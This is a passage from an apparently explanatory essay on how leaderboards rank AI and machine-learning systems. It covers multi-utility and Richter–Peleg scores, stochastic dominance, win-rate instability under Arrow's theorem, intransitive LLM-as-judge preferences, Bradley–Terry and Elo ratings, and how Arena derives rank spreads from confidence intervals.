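One remedy is to use several scores and accept a comparison only if it holds on every score. Economists call a set of scores a multi-utility representation if P₁ ≲ P₂ holds exactly when u(P₁) ≤ u(P₂) for every score u in the set. The two-rate rule has this form, with recall and the true negative rate as the scores.

Every preorder has such a representation, a result that *A topological study for the existence of lower-semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utilities* (2024) credits to Özgür Evren and Efe Ok, who published it in 2011. A short proof uses one score for each performance Q:

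u_Q(P) = 1 if Q ≲ P, and 0 otherwise

If P₁ ≲ P₂, then by transitivity any Q with Q ≲ P₁ also satisfies Q ≲ P₂, so no score is lower for P₂ than for P₁. Conversely, suppose no score is lower for P₂ than for P₁. The score for Q = P₁ is 1 for P₁ by reflexivity, so it is also 1 for P₂, which means P₁ ≲ P₂.

Even the harm-first rule has such a representation, but it needs uncountably many scores. If countably many were enough, we could rescale each score to lie between 0 and 1, multiply the nth score by 1/2ⁿ and add them up. The sum would be a single score that represents the rule, which is impossible.

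The main practical drawback of adding scores is that each one can only remove comparisons. If m scores rank two systems independently and at random, with no ties, they all agree with probability 2/2ᵐ, which is 50% for two scores, about 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. Real scores usually agree more often than this, but a long list of criteria can still leave most pairs of systems incomparable.

### One score that respects every strict preference

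The other remedy keeps a single score but weakens the requirements on it. A Richter–Peleg representation, named after Marcel Richter and Bezalel Peleg, is a score that gives equivalent performances the same value and a better performance a higher value than a worse one. Incomparable performances can get any values.

For the two-rate rule, the sum of the two rates is such a score, and so is any weighted average of them with positive weights. Recall alone is not, because it ties filters that differ only in false alarms. F1 is not one either, because it gives both D and G a zero although D is better under the rule.

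Gorno and Monteiro stress that such a score is useful for choosing a system. A system that beats another under the original rule always has a higher score, so an organiser who picks the system with the highest score never picks one that another system beats.

The disadvantage is that the ordering can't be recovered from the score. A tie may mean that two systems are equivalent or that they are incomparable. A gap may reflect a strict preference or only the choice of score. All six pairs among filters A to D are incomparable under the two-rate rule, yet a weighted average of the rates can put any of them first:

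| Weight on recall | First place |
|---|---|
| below 0.009 | D |
| 0.009 to 0.077 | B |
| 0.077 to 0.438 | A |
| above 0.438 | C |

A system can be unbeaten under the two-rate rule and still never have the highest weighted average, whatever the weights. Suppose one filter has 0.74 for both rates, a second has 0.9 and 0.6, and a third has 0.6 and 0.9. Neither of the others beats the first under the two-rate rule, but the first always averages 0.74, and for any weights at least one of the others averages 0.75 or more. A Richter–Peleg score that is not a weighted average could rank the first filter highest, but it would then break the third axiom. For example, the geometric mean of the two rates ranks the first filter highest and breaks the axiom with these same three filters.

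Not every preorder has a Richter–Peleg representation. The harm-first rule has none, because it is a total preorder, and such a representation would be an ordinary score, which the rule lacks. For countable sets, Gorno and Monteiro prove that a relation has a Richter–Peleg score exactly when no cycle of "worse than or equivalent to" contains a strict preference. Every preorder meets this condition, so any finite leaderboard based on one has such a score. The rule that ignores gaps in recall of up to 0.2 fails the condition, because it treats B as equivalent to A and A as equivalent to C, which would require all three to have the same score, but treats B as worse than C.

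The two remedies can be combined by using a set of scores that each respect every strict preference. *Characterization of the existence of semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations* (2020) cites a theorem that this is possible exactly when at least one such score exists. For the two-rate rule, the set of all weighted averages with positive weights works, because one filter is at least as good as another on both rates exactly when it is at least as good under every such weighting.

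### Stochastic dominance between systems

Stochastic dominance applies the idea of unanimous scores to distributions of results. Suppose each trial draws a data set at random and records a classifier's accuracy on it. One classifier dominates another if, for every accuracy level, it is at least as likely to reach that level. Every utility function that never falls as accuracy rises gives each classifier a score, its expected utility. Dominance is equivalent to scoring at least as high under all of these functions.

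With several metrics, the outcome of a trial is a list of values, and a utility function must never fall when any value rises. So many functions meet this condition that they rarely all agree. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, narrow the set by using the sizes of differences on metrics with a meaningful scale. If one improvement is at least as large as another on every such metric, its gain in utility must be at least as large. A further parameter, δ, sets the smallest gap in utility between a better and a worse list, with utility scaled from 0 to 1. Raising δ excludes more functions, so it can only add comparisons. The result is always a preorder, and a linear program can check each pair.

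They compared eight classifiers on 16 two-class data sets. The three metrics were accuracy, the area under the ROC curve and the Brier score, which measures the error of predicted probabilities. Four of the classifiers used decision trees and four were linear models:

- With δ = 0, gradient-boosted trees came first. Random forests and boosted stumps (very small trees) shared second place but were incomparable with each other.
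- With δ = 0.004, ridge regression also dominated two related linear methods, the lasso and the elastic net.
- With δ = 0.0077, the highest value the data allowed, an ordinary generalized linear model dominated all three.

Random forests and boosted stumps were incomparable at every δ, as were the lasso and the elastic net, so no value of δ gave a complete ranking. Ordinary stochastic dominance, which ignores the sizes of differences, ranked only two of the 28 pairs. In both pairs, a boosted method beat a single decision tree.

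The data sets are only a sample, so Jansen and colleagues also tested which comparisons were statistically significant. With δ = 0, none were significant after correcting for the number of tests. With δ = 0.00001, they report 11 significant comparisons. Every other method beat the single tree, and gradient-boosted trees also beat boosted stumps and three of the linear methods. Eleven is probably too many. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the 56 possible one-way comparisons, would keep only four, all of them wins over the single tree.

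They argue that, unlike in rank-based methods, adding a classifier cannot affect how two others compare. This is true if the possible lists of metric values are fixed in advance. But their calculation can use only the values observed, in which case a new classifier adds values, and these add conditions on the utility functions. Suppose one classifier gets results a and d on two data sets, another gets b and c, and a < b < c < d on a scale where only the order matters. With δ = 0.15, the two are incomparable. If a third classifier gets two different results between c and d, the utility of c can be at most 0.55 and that of b at most 0.40. Their sum is below 1, the combined utility of a and d, so the first classifier now dominates the second. A new classifier can thus make two others comparable, but it can't reverse an existing comparison.

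### Later work on dominance

*Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) reports the set of classifiers that no other classifier strictly dominates, instead of a full ranking. It compares this set with the Pareto front, which excludes a classifier only if a single competitor beats it on every data set.

In one of their examples, two classifiers take equally long on each of four data sets. The first has accuracies of 0.75, 0.85, 0.91 and 0.96, and the second has 0.99, 0.91, 0.85 and 0.75. Each is more accurate on two data sets, so both are on the Pareto front. But the second has the better distribution, because its sorted accuracies match the first's except that its best is 0.99 instead of 0.96.

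The main experiment compared seven classifiers on 80 data sets by accuracy, training time and prediction time. A single decision tree dominated four of the others, leaving the tree, random forests and k-nearest neighbours undominated, whereas the Pareto front contained all seven. A further test found that support vector machines, one of the four dominated methods, were competitive with a smaller group that excluded the tree. This result would have remained significant even if up to seven of the 80 data sets had come from an unrelated source.

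In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) apply the method to language models. They compared human-written text with text from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model under five decoding strategies, or ways of choosing each next word from the model's probabilities. The criteria were one automatic quality score and two human ratings. The method suits human ratings well because the difference between two ratings has no clear size. They concluded that human text is still at least competitive with all five strategies. They also found that few text-generation papers evaluate several criteria jointly, and that the share fell from 10.2% in 2022 to 7.6% in 2024.

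Other researchers use dominance to produce a complete ranking. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) measures how far each model is from dominating each of the others, then combines these measurements to rank the models. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (2024) extends dominance testing to several metrics at once. Ranking each model against all the others makes every pair comparable, but a model's score then depends on which other models are included.

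Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, ask when several metrics support a single ranking. They compare models in pairs, and the model that does better on a majority of the metrics wins. They tested this on language-model results for 57 exam subjects from HELM, a suite that reports several metrics for each model. In 51 of the subjects, at least one set of three accuracy and efficiency metrics produced a cycle. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4.

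But they also prove that majority voting gives a consistent ranking if the metrics are "single-peaked". Metrics are single-peaked if we can arrange the models in a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and, on each side of it, ranks models lower the further away they are. They checked 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, and in 1,426 of them, about 41%, the metrics were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. An organiser can run this check before deciding whether to publish a single ranking.

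### One number or an incomplete ranking

People who want a single number argue that somebody has to choose, because an operator deploys one filter and a competition has one first prize. A list of three undominated classifiers doesn't settle either choice, and a Pareto front containing all seven gives almost no guidance. If the organiser won't weigh the criteria, someone else will, perhaps without stating the weights. A published score at least lets critics see the weights and object to them. Piérard and colleagues accept that a choice is needed, but not that one ranking should serve everyone. They want each user to set the importances and get a complete ranking for their own application.

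Jansen and colleagues argue that an evaluator should avoid combining criteria unless the problem itself suggests how. Weights can decide the winner, as they do for the four filters, and it may be hard to justify one set over another. Some criteria, such as human ratings, can't meaningfully be averaged. In a complete ranking, differences that come from the weights then look like results of the evaluation.

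Whether a single score is the better choice depends on who is choosing. An operator who knows how much harm a missed prompt and a false alarm each cause has good reason to use one score, and gains little from learning that A and B are incomparable for people who weigh those errors differently. The organiser of a public leaderboard usually doesn't know how users weigh the errors, so a single ranking imposes one set of weights on all of them. The organiser can instead publish the comparisons that hold under every reasonable weighting and let users apply their own weights to settle the rest. If a competition needs a winner, the organiser can choose one using a Richter–Peleg score announced in advance. No other entry will beat that winner, but the organiser should say which entries were incomparable with it.

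When two systems are incomparable because the test was too small to show which is better, more data may settle the matter. A and B, however, are incomparable because one catches more harmful prompts and the other raises fewer false alarms. If their true rates differ in this way, more testing will not rank them.

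## Rankings that a score on performances does not induce

A score on performances gives each system a number that depends only on that system's own results. Many published rankings also depend on other things, such as other entrants' results, a judge's choice between two answers, or the estimated error of each number. These rankings can lack properties that an ordering induced by a score always has on that score's domain.

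| Practice | Compares every pair | Transitive | Unaffected by other entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| win rate against all entrants | yes | yes | no |
| mean score over tasks | yes | yes | yes |
| majority of pairwise judgements | yes | not always | yes |
| Bradley–Terry or Elo rating | yes | yes | no |
| small differences count as ties | yes | not always | yes |
| small differences count as incomparable | no | yes | yes |

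The mean over tasks is the only practice in the table that is a score, but its ranking can change with the scale each task uses to report results.

### Win rates depend on who else enters

A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons with other models that it wins, counting each task separately. Suppose that models K and L run three tasks, and K does better on two of them. K then has two wins and L has one. Models M and N enter, and the tasks now rank the four models as follows:

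| Task | Best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | K, L, M, N |
| 2 | K, L, M, N |
| 3 | L, M, N, K |

K wins three comparisons on each of the first two tasks and none on the third, for a total of 6. L wins 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 and moves ahead, although neither model's results have changed.

On each task, the better of two models gets one more win than the other, plus one for every model that ranks between them. M and N rank between L and K only on the third task, so adding them raises L's total relative to K's. Since M and N are also worse than L on every task, L's developer could overtake K by entering two weakened copies of L.

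With a fixed set of models, the win rate still gives a total preorder, because it assigns every model a number. As with average ranks, a model that beats another on every task ranks higher no matter which other models are included.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, connect the problem to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result on voting from 1950. They treat tasks as voters and models as candidates. With three or more models, no rule that turns task rankings into one complete and transitive ranking can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of task rankings:

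- no single task always decides the order
- a model that beats another on every task ranks above it
- the order of two models depends only on which of them does better on each task

The win rate meets the first two conditions but fails the third. In Zhang and Hardt's example, two models tie with 10 wins each over nine tasks. Adding a fourth model puts one of them ahead by 19 wins to 16. (The paper prints 17 instead of 16, which does not affect the result.) An organiser can meet all three conditions by giving up completeness and ranking one model above another only when the results on all tasks agree.

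To see how unstable real benchmarks are, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models in each of 11 benchmarks that rank by win rate. They searched the other models for the set whose addition would most change the order of those top models. In more than half of the benchmarks, some model moved by at least half the length of the list.

This result is less dramatic than it sounds for some of the benchmarks. Seven of the 11 come from HEIM, a suite that ranks 26 image generators, so the top fifth has about five models and half the length of that list is two places. The search also looks for the worst case, which ordinary submissions may never produce. But the top fifth of HELM's accuracy ranking has 13 models, and its order also changed considerably.

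Benchmarks with more disagreement between tasks generally had a larger share of pairs change order (correlation 0.61). This makes sense because adding models can reverse a pair only if each model in the pair beats the other on some task.

Gordienko and colleagues found the same problem when rankings are combined across metrics instead of tasks. They ranked 15 models on high school world history by their average rank on accuracy, response time and output length, which gives the same order as the win rate. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, which increased GPT-3.5's lead over Claude 3 Opus in the response time ranking. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 exam subjects.

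One remedy is to compare every model with a fixed set of reference models. A model's win rate against them then depends only on its own performance, so it is a score. The ranking still depends on which references are chosen. If M and N are the references, L wins all six of its comparisons and K wins four, so L stays ahead of K whichever models are added later, but other references could put K ahead.

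HELM originally ranked models by mean win rate but has moved away from it in its newer leaderboards. *HELM Arabic* (2025), an announcement from Stanford CRFM, which runs HELM, reports a mean score over seven benchmarks. HELM's Long Context leaderboard, launched three months earlier, also uses a mean score. This change removes the rankings' dependence on which models are entered, but neither announcement explains the choice, so it's unclear whether that was the reason.

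### Averages need a common scale

Mean F1 and mean intersection over union (IoU) can rank two systems in opposite orders, as they did for the two segmentation systems. Suppose system K has an F1 of 0.9 on one task and 0.1 on another, while system L has 0.52 on both. L has the higher mean F1, 0.52 against 0.50, but K has the higher mean IoU, 0.435 against 0.351. A mean depends on the sizes of the differences between scores, and converting F1 to IoU changes those sizes.

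Some comparisons hold under every such conversion. If the same increasing function applies to all tasks, K's mean is guaranteed to stay at least as high as L's only if K's results stochastically dominate L's. They don't here, because K's worst result is below L's worst, even though its best is above L's best. If each task can have a different increasing function, K must do at least as well as L on every task, which is a stricter requirement.

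Stanford CRFM's Long Context leaderboard shows how much the scale can matter in practice. It averages five tasks that test models on very long inputs. On a multiple-choice task about novels, the 11 models score between 0.72 and 0.97. On a task that asks for summaries of novels, they score between 0.110 and 0.176, so even the largest gap there contributes little to the mean. One alternative is to stretch each task's scores so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. Another is to count wins, with half a win for a tie. The top five models come out as follows, with positions in brackets:

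| Model | Mean score | Mean after stretching | Wins out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 (1) | 0.940 (1) | 46 (1) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 (2) | 0.699 (2) | 32.5 (5) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 (3) | 0.689 (5) | 35 (3) |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 (4) | 0.692 (3) | 33.5 (4) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 (5) | 0.690 (4) | 36 (2) |

GPT-4.1 comes first under all three methods, but the order of the next four models depends on the method. The differences between those four are small and each task has only 100 questions, so another sample of questions could easily change their order too.

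Stretching the scores also makes the ranking depend on the other entrants again, because the best and worst models set the scale. GPT-4.1 nano is tenth of the 11 models on mean score and has the lowest result on one of the question-answering tasks. Removing it spreads out the stretched scores on that task, and Gemini 2.0 Flash moves back ahead of Palmyra X5.

Fixed endpoints avoid this because they depend on the task and not on the entrants. As Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* explains, the Open LLM Leaderboard subtracts the score that random guessing would get on each task and puts the results on a scale from 0 to 100. This rescaling still changes the weights of the tasks. On a multiple-choice task with four options, guessing gets 25%, so the remaining 75 points stretch to 100 and each point counts for a third more. Suppose K scores 70% on such a task and 40% on one where guessing gets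 nothing, while L scores 60% and 52%. L has the higher raw mean, 56% against 55%, but K has the higher normalised mean, 50 against 49.3.

Zhang and Hardt tested seven benchmarks that rank models by mean score. Replacing some of a task's labels with random ones shrinks the differences between models' scores on that task but should not change the models' order on it. If half of the labels are random, the differences halve, which has the same effect on the overall ranking as halving the task's weight. Zhang and Hardt searched for the amounts of noise that would change each benchmark's ranking most. On a version of the Open LLM Leaderboard with six tasks and 100 models, 54% of the pairs of models changed order, compared with 11% on GLUE, a set of more similar language tasks.

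The search allowed about 99% of a task's labels to be random, which nearly removes the task from the average. When at least half of the labels were intact, 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard still changed order. The 13% figure is probably a better guide to how much reasonable disagreement about weights could matter.

Averaging ranks instead of scores makes the scale of the scores irrelevant, but the result then depends on which systems are compared. This can still be a good choice for some purposes. Piérard and colleagues compared ten ways to predict how the 40 CDnet methods would rank on a new video, including means and medians of ranks and of scores, and a method that combined the performances first. The mean rank on videos of the same category gave the best average prediction for 83.8% of the possible weightings of the four outcomes. The set of 40 methods was fixed, so no new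 entrant could change the ranks.

### Cycles in pairwise judgements

Some benchmarks use open-ended requests, such as writing a letter, and have no correct answers to count. An evaluator may instead ask a judge, now often a language model, which of two answers is better. If the judge prefers system K's answer to L's, L's to M's and M's to K's, no ranking of the three is consistent with all three judgements.

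Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens. They used the instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests, and 20 models. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo acted as judges. For each pair of answers, the judge saw both possible orders, twice each, and Xu and colleagues averaged the resulting preferences. They then chose four groups of three models and counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences violated transitivity:

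| The three models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| clearly different in strength | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| one clearly best, the other two close | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| one clearly worst, the other two close | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| all three close | 8.45% | 20.87% |

If a coin toss decided each of the three pairs, the results would form a cycle 25% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo was therefore only slightly more consistent than chance, even when the models being compared differed clearly. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent, though less so when the models were similar in strength.

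Part of the cause is position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, position affected at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of the instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo sometimes produced cycles even when its preferences did not depend on the order of the answers. Xu and colleagues suggest that it may apply different criteria to different pairs.

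Showing both orders reduced violations by 17% to 44% for GPT-4-Turbo, compared with choosing an order at random. A checklist of criteria helped slightly. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased violations, and so did allowing it to declare ties. Both judges are several generations old, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

Cycles on individual instructions need not produce a cycle in the overall results. After averaging over all instructions, Xu and colleagues found no cycle among the 20 models when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. A judge can also be consistent on every instruction and still produce a cycle overall. If it ranks the models K, L, M on the first instruction, L, M, K on the second and M, K, L on the third, then K beats L, L beats M and M beats K, each by two to one. Better judges can't remove cycles of this kind, because the cycles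 come from real differences in what the models do well.

AlpacaEval avoids cycles by comparing every model with a single baseline, GPT-4-Turbo, and ranking the models by their win rate against it. For a fixed judge and baseline, the win rate is a score, so the ranking is a total preorder, and adding a model doesn't change the order of the others. But a different baseline can give a different ranking. Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings, and on average 61% had the same position in any given pair of rankings.

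Even without cycles, ranking models by their win rate against a baseline can place one model above another that it ties with directly. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o had a 50% win rate against each other, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo therefore ranks above GPT-4o when Claude 3 Opus is the baseline.

### Bradley–Terry and Elo ratings

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, combines results against many opponents. It gives each model i a strength βᵢ and assumes that:

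probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + exp(βⱼ − βᵢ))

The fit chooses the strengths that make the observed results most likely. Elo ratings, which chess players use, express the same relationship on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

Since every model gets one number, the ratings always give a total preorder, even if the results form a cycle. Suppose K beats L in 70% of their comparisons, L beats M in 70% and M beats K in 70%, with equally many comparisons for each pair. The best fit gives all three the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. Three evenly matched models would get the same ratings, so a reader who sees only the ratings cannot tell that each model beats one of the others 70% of the time.

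When results are less symmetrical, the Bradley–Terry ranking can place a model below one it usually beats. At the best fit, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Therefore, if every pair is compared equally often, a model with more wins has a higher strength, and the Bradley–Terry ranking is the same as the ranking by win rate.

Bradley–Terry ratings depend on the other entrants, just as win rates do. In the example with K, L, M and N, K had the higher rating before M and N entered. With all four entered, if each of the three tasks counts as one comparison for each pair, L has 7 wins and K has 6, so L gets the higher rating. The fitted model gives L about a 61% chance of beating K, although L won only one of their three comparisons.

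The ranking can also depend on how often each pair meets. In the 70% cycle, suppose K and L meet 1,000 times and the other two pairs 100 times each. K then ranks first, M second and L third. If L and M meet 1,000 times instead, L ranks first, K second and M third. The percentages are the same in both cases, so the pair with the most comparisons determines the order. If the model's assumption holds, the schedule affects only the precision of the ratings. An organiser can check the assumption by comparing the predicted percentage for each pair with the observed one.

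Elo ratings that change after every game have another weakness. In this version of Elo, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard where people enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. According to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), it once used an Elo system, whose settings control how drastically a win or loss changes the rankings.

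The order of the games can also affect these ratings. Suppose K and L both start at 1,000 points, play two games and win one each, and a game can change a rating by at most 32 points. If K wins first, the ratings become 1,016 and 984. L then wins the second game, and K loses about 17.5 points and finishes at 998.5, behind L's 1,001.5. If L had won first, K would finish ahead. Favoring the more recent winner is reasonable for chess players, whose strength changes, but it makes little sense for two unchanged models. A Bradley–Terry fit to the same two games gives a tie.

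The leaderboard, now called Arena, uses the Bradley–Terry model. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes the software that fits the model and calculates confidence intervals. An extension accounts for contextual features, and Arena uses it for a leaderboard that controls for answer style. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy dated April 30, 2026, notes that the organisation has published its ranking software and releases a fraction of its votes.

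Bradley–Terry can work well when cycles are rare. Xu and colleagues compared all 20 models with each other, fitted Bradley–Terry strengths and checked the ranking against human votes on Chatbot Arena. After a correction for answer length, Kendall's rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.863, compared with 0.821 for AlpacaEval, which compares each model with a single baseline. The improvement is small, since 13 of the 190 pairs of models were in the opposite order to the human ranking instead of 17.

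Comparing every pair also takes more work, because a new model in a field of 20 would need to face 20 opponents instead of one. Xu and colleagues propose a tournament that pairs the new model with opponents near its estimated strength, so the number of opponents grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. The tournament's rankings agreed with the human votes almost as well as those from the full set of comparisons.

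### Margins of error

These numbers are estimates, so a small difference may be due to chance. Suppose three systems score 60, 62 and 64, and the organiser counts only differences larger than 3 as meaningful. The organiser can't distinguish 60 from 62, or 62 from 64, but can distinguish 60 from 64.

If "not distinguishable" means equivalent, the ranking is not transitive, and neither was the rule that ignored small gaps in recall. A score of 64 ties with 62, and 62 ties with 60, but 64 does not tie with 60. An organiser could restore transitivity by merging all systems connected by a chain of ties. But if neighbours on the leaderboard are never more than 3 points apart, all the systems then tie, even if the first and last are 50 points apart.

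If "not distinguishable" means incomparable, the relation is a preorder. One performance is worse than another exactly when its score is more than 3 points lower, and each performance is equivalent only to itself. If P₁ is more than 3 points below P₂, and P₂ is more than 3 points below P₃, then P₁ is more than 6 points below P₃, so the relation is transitive.

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce introduced orderings of this kind, called semiorders, in 1956 to describe human preferences. A person may prefer more of something to less but be unable to notice small differences. Many unnoticeable differences can add up to a noticeable one, so a person can be indifferent between each amount and the next but still prefer the largest to the smallest.

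A single score generally cannot induce a semiorder, for the same reason that it cannot induce the two-rate rule. If a fourth system scores 66, for example, the systems at 60 and 62 are both worse than it but incomparable with each other. The original score is still a Richter–Peleg representation, so an organiser can list the systems by score, as long as readers know which differences to ignore.

Two patterns can never occur in a semiorder:

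- Two separate pairs, in which P₁ is worse than P₂ and Q₁ is worse than Q₂, with no other comparisons. If Q₁'s score is at least P₁'s, then Q₂ is more than the margin above P₁ as well, so P₁ and Q₂ are comparable. Otherwise Q₁ and P₂ are comparable for the same reason.
- A chain of three performances, each worse than the next, and a fourth that is incomparable with all of them. The ends of the chain are more than two margins apart, so no score can be within one margin of both.

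If a preorder on a finite set avoids both patterns, and no two different performances are equivalent in it, then it is a semiorder for some choice of scores and a single margin.

Leaderboards rarely have a single margin, because models with fewer votes have wider confidence intervals. Suppose three established models are rated 1,480, 1,490 and 1,500, each ±2, and a new model is rated 1,490 ± 20. If an organiser counts one model as worse only when its whole interval lies below the other's, the established models form a chain of three and the new model is incomparable with all of them. This is the second forbidden pattern, so the ordering is not a semiorder. It is an interval order, a more general kind of ordering in which the intervals can have different widths. An interval order is still transitive when overlapping intervals count as incomparable.

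### How Arena derives ranks from confidence intervals

Arena used to show the ties implied by its confidence intervals directly in the ranks. It now reports two things, which Arena's *Ranking Method* defines. The raw rank is a model's position by score, and every model has a different one. The rank spread gives the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow:

- best rank = 1 + the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's
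- worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's

With scores of 60, 62 and 64 and an interval of ±1.5 around each, the results are:

| Score | Interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 62.5 to 65.5 | 1 | 1–2 |
| 62 | 60.5 to 63.5 | 2 | 1–3 |
| 60 | 58.5 to 61.5 | 3 | 2–3 |

The best rank is the lower bound in the first axiom of Piérard and colleagues when the preorder is the interval order. The worst rank is the wider upper bound considered earlier for filter D, which also counts incomparable systems. The raw ranks satisfy the axiom for the ordering by score but violate it for the interval order, because 62 would have to share first place.

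Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. Models with overlapping intervals always have overlapping spreads, but models with separate intervals can have them too. In the table, the intervals of the models at 60 and 64 are separate, but both spreads include rank 2, so Arena counts the models as tied.

These ties are not transitive either. If a model with 66 ± 1.5 joins, the spreads become:

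| Score | Rank spread |
|---|---|
| 66 | 1–2 |
| 64 | 1–3 |
| 62 | 2–4 |
| 60 | 3–4 |

A score of 60 ties with 62, and 62 ties with 66, but 60 does not tie with 66. It would be more accurate to call tied models "not clearly separated" and to use the intervals to compare a particular pair.

Even the intervals are only a rough guide to whether a difference is due to chance. If two scores have independent errors and 95% intervals of ±1.5, the 95% margin for their difference is about 2.1, but their intervals overlap until the scores are 3 apart. Scores of 60 and 62.5 therefore differ significantly even though their intervals overlap, so checking for overlap is too cautious for such pairs. But a rank spread relies on every model's interval at once, and if 100 models have 95% intervals, about five will miss the true score. These two errors work in opposite directions, so a rank spread does not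 have an exact 95% guarantee.
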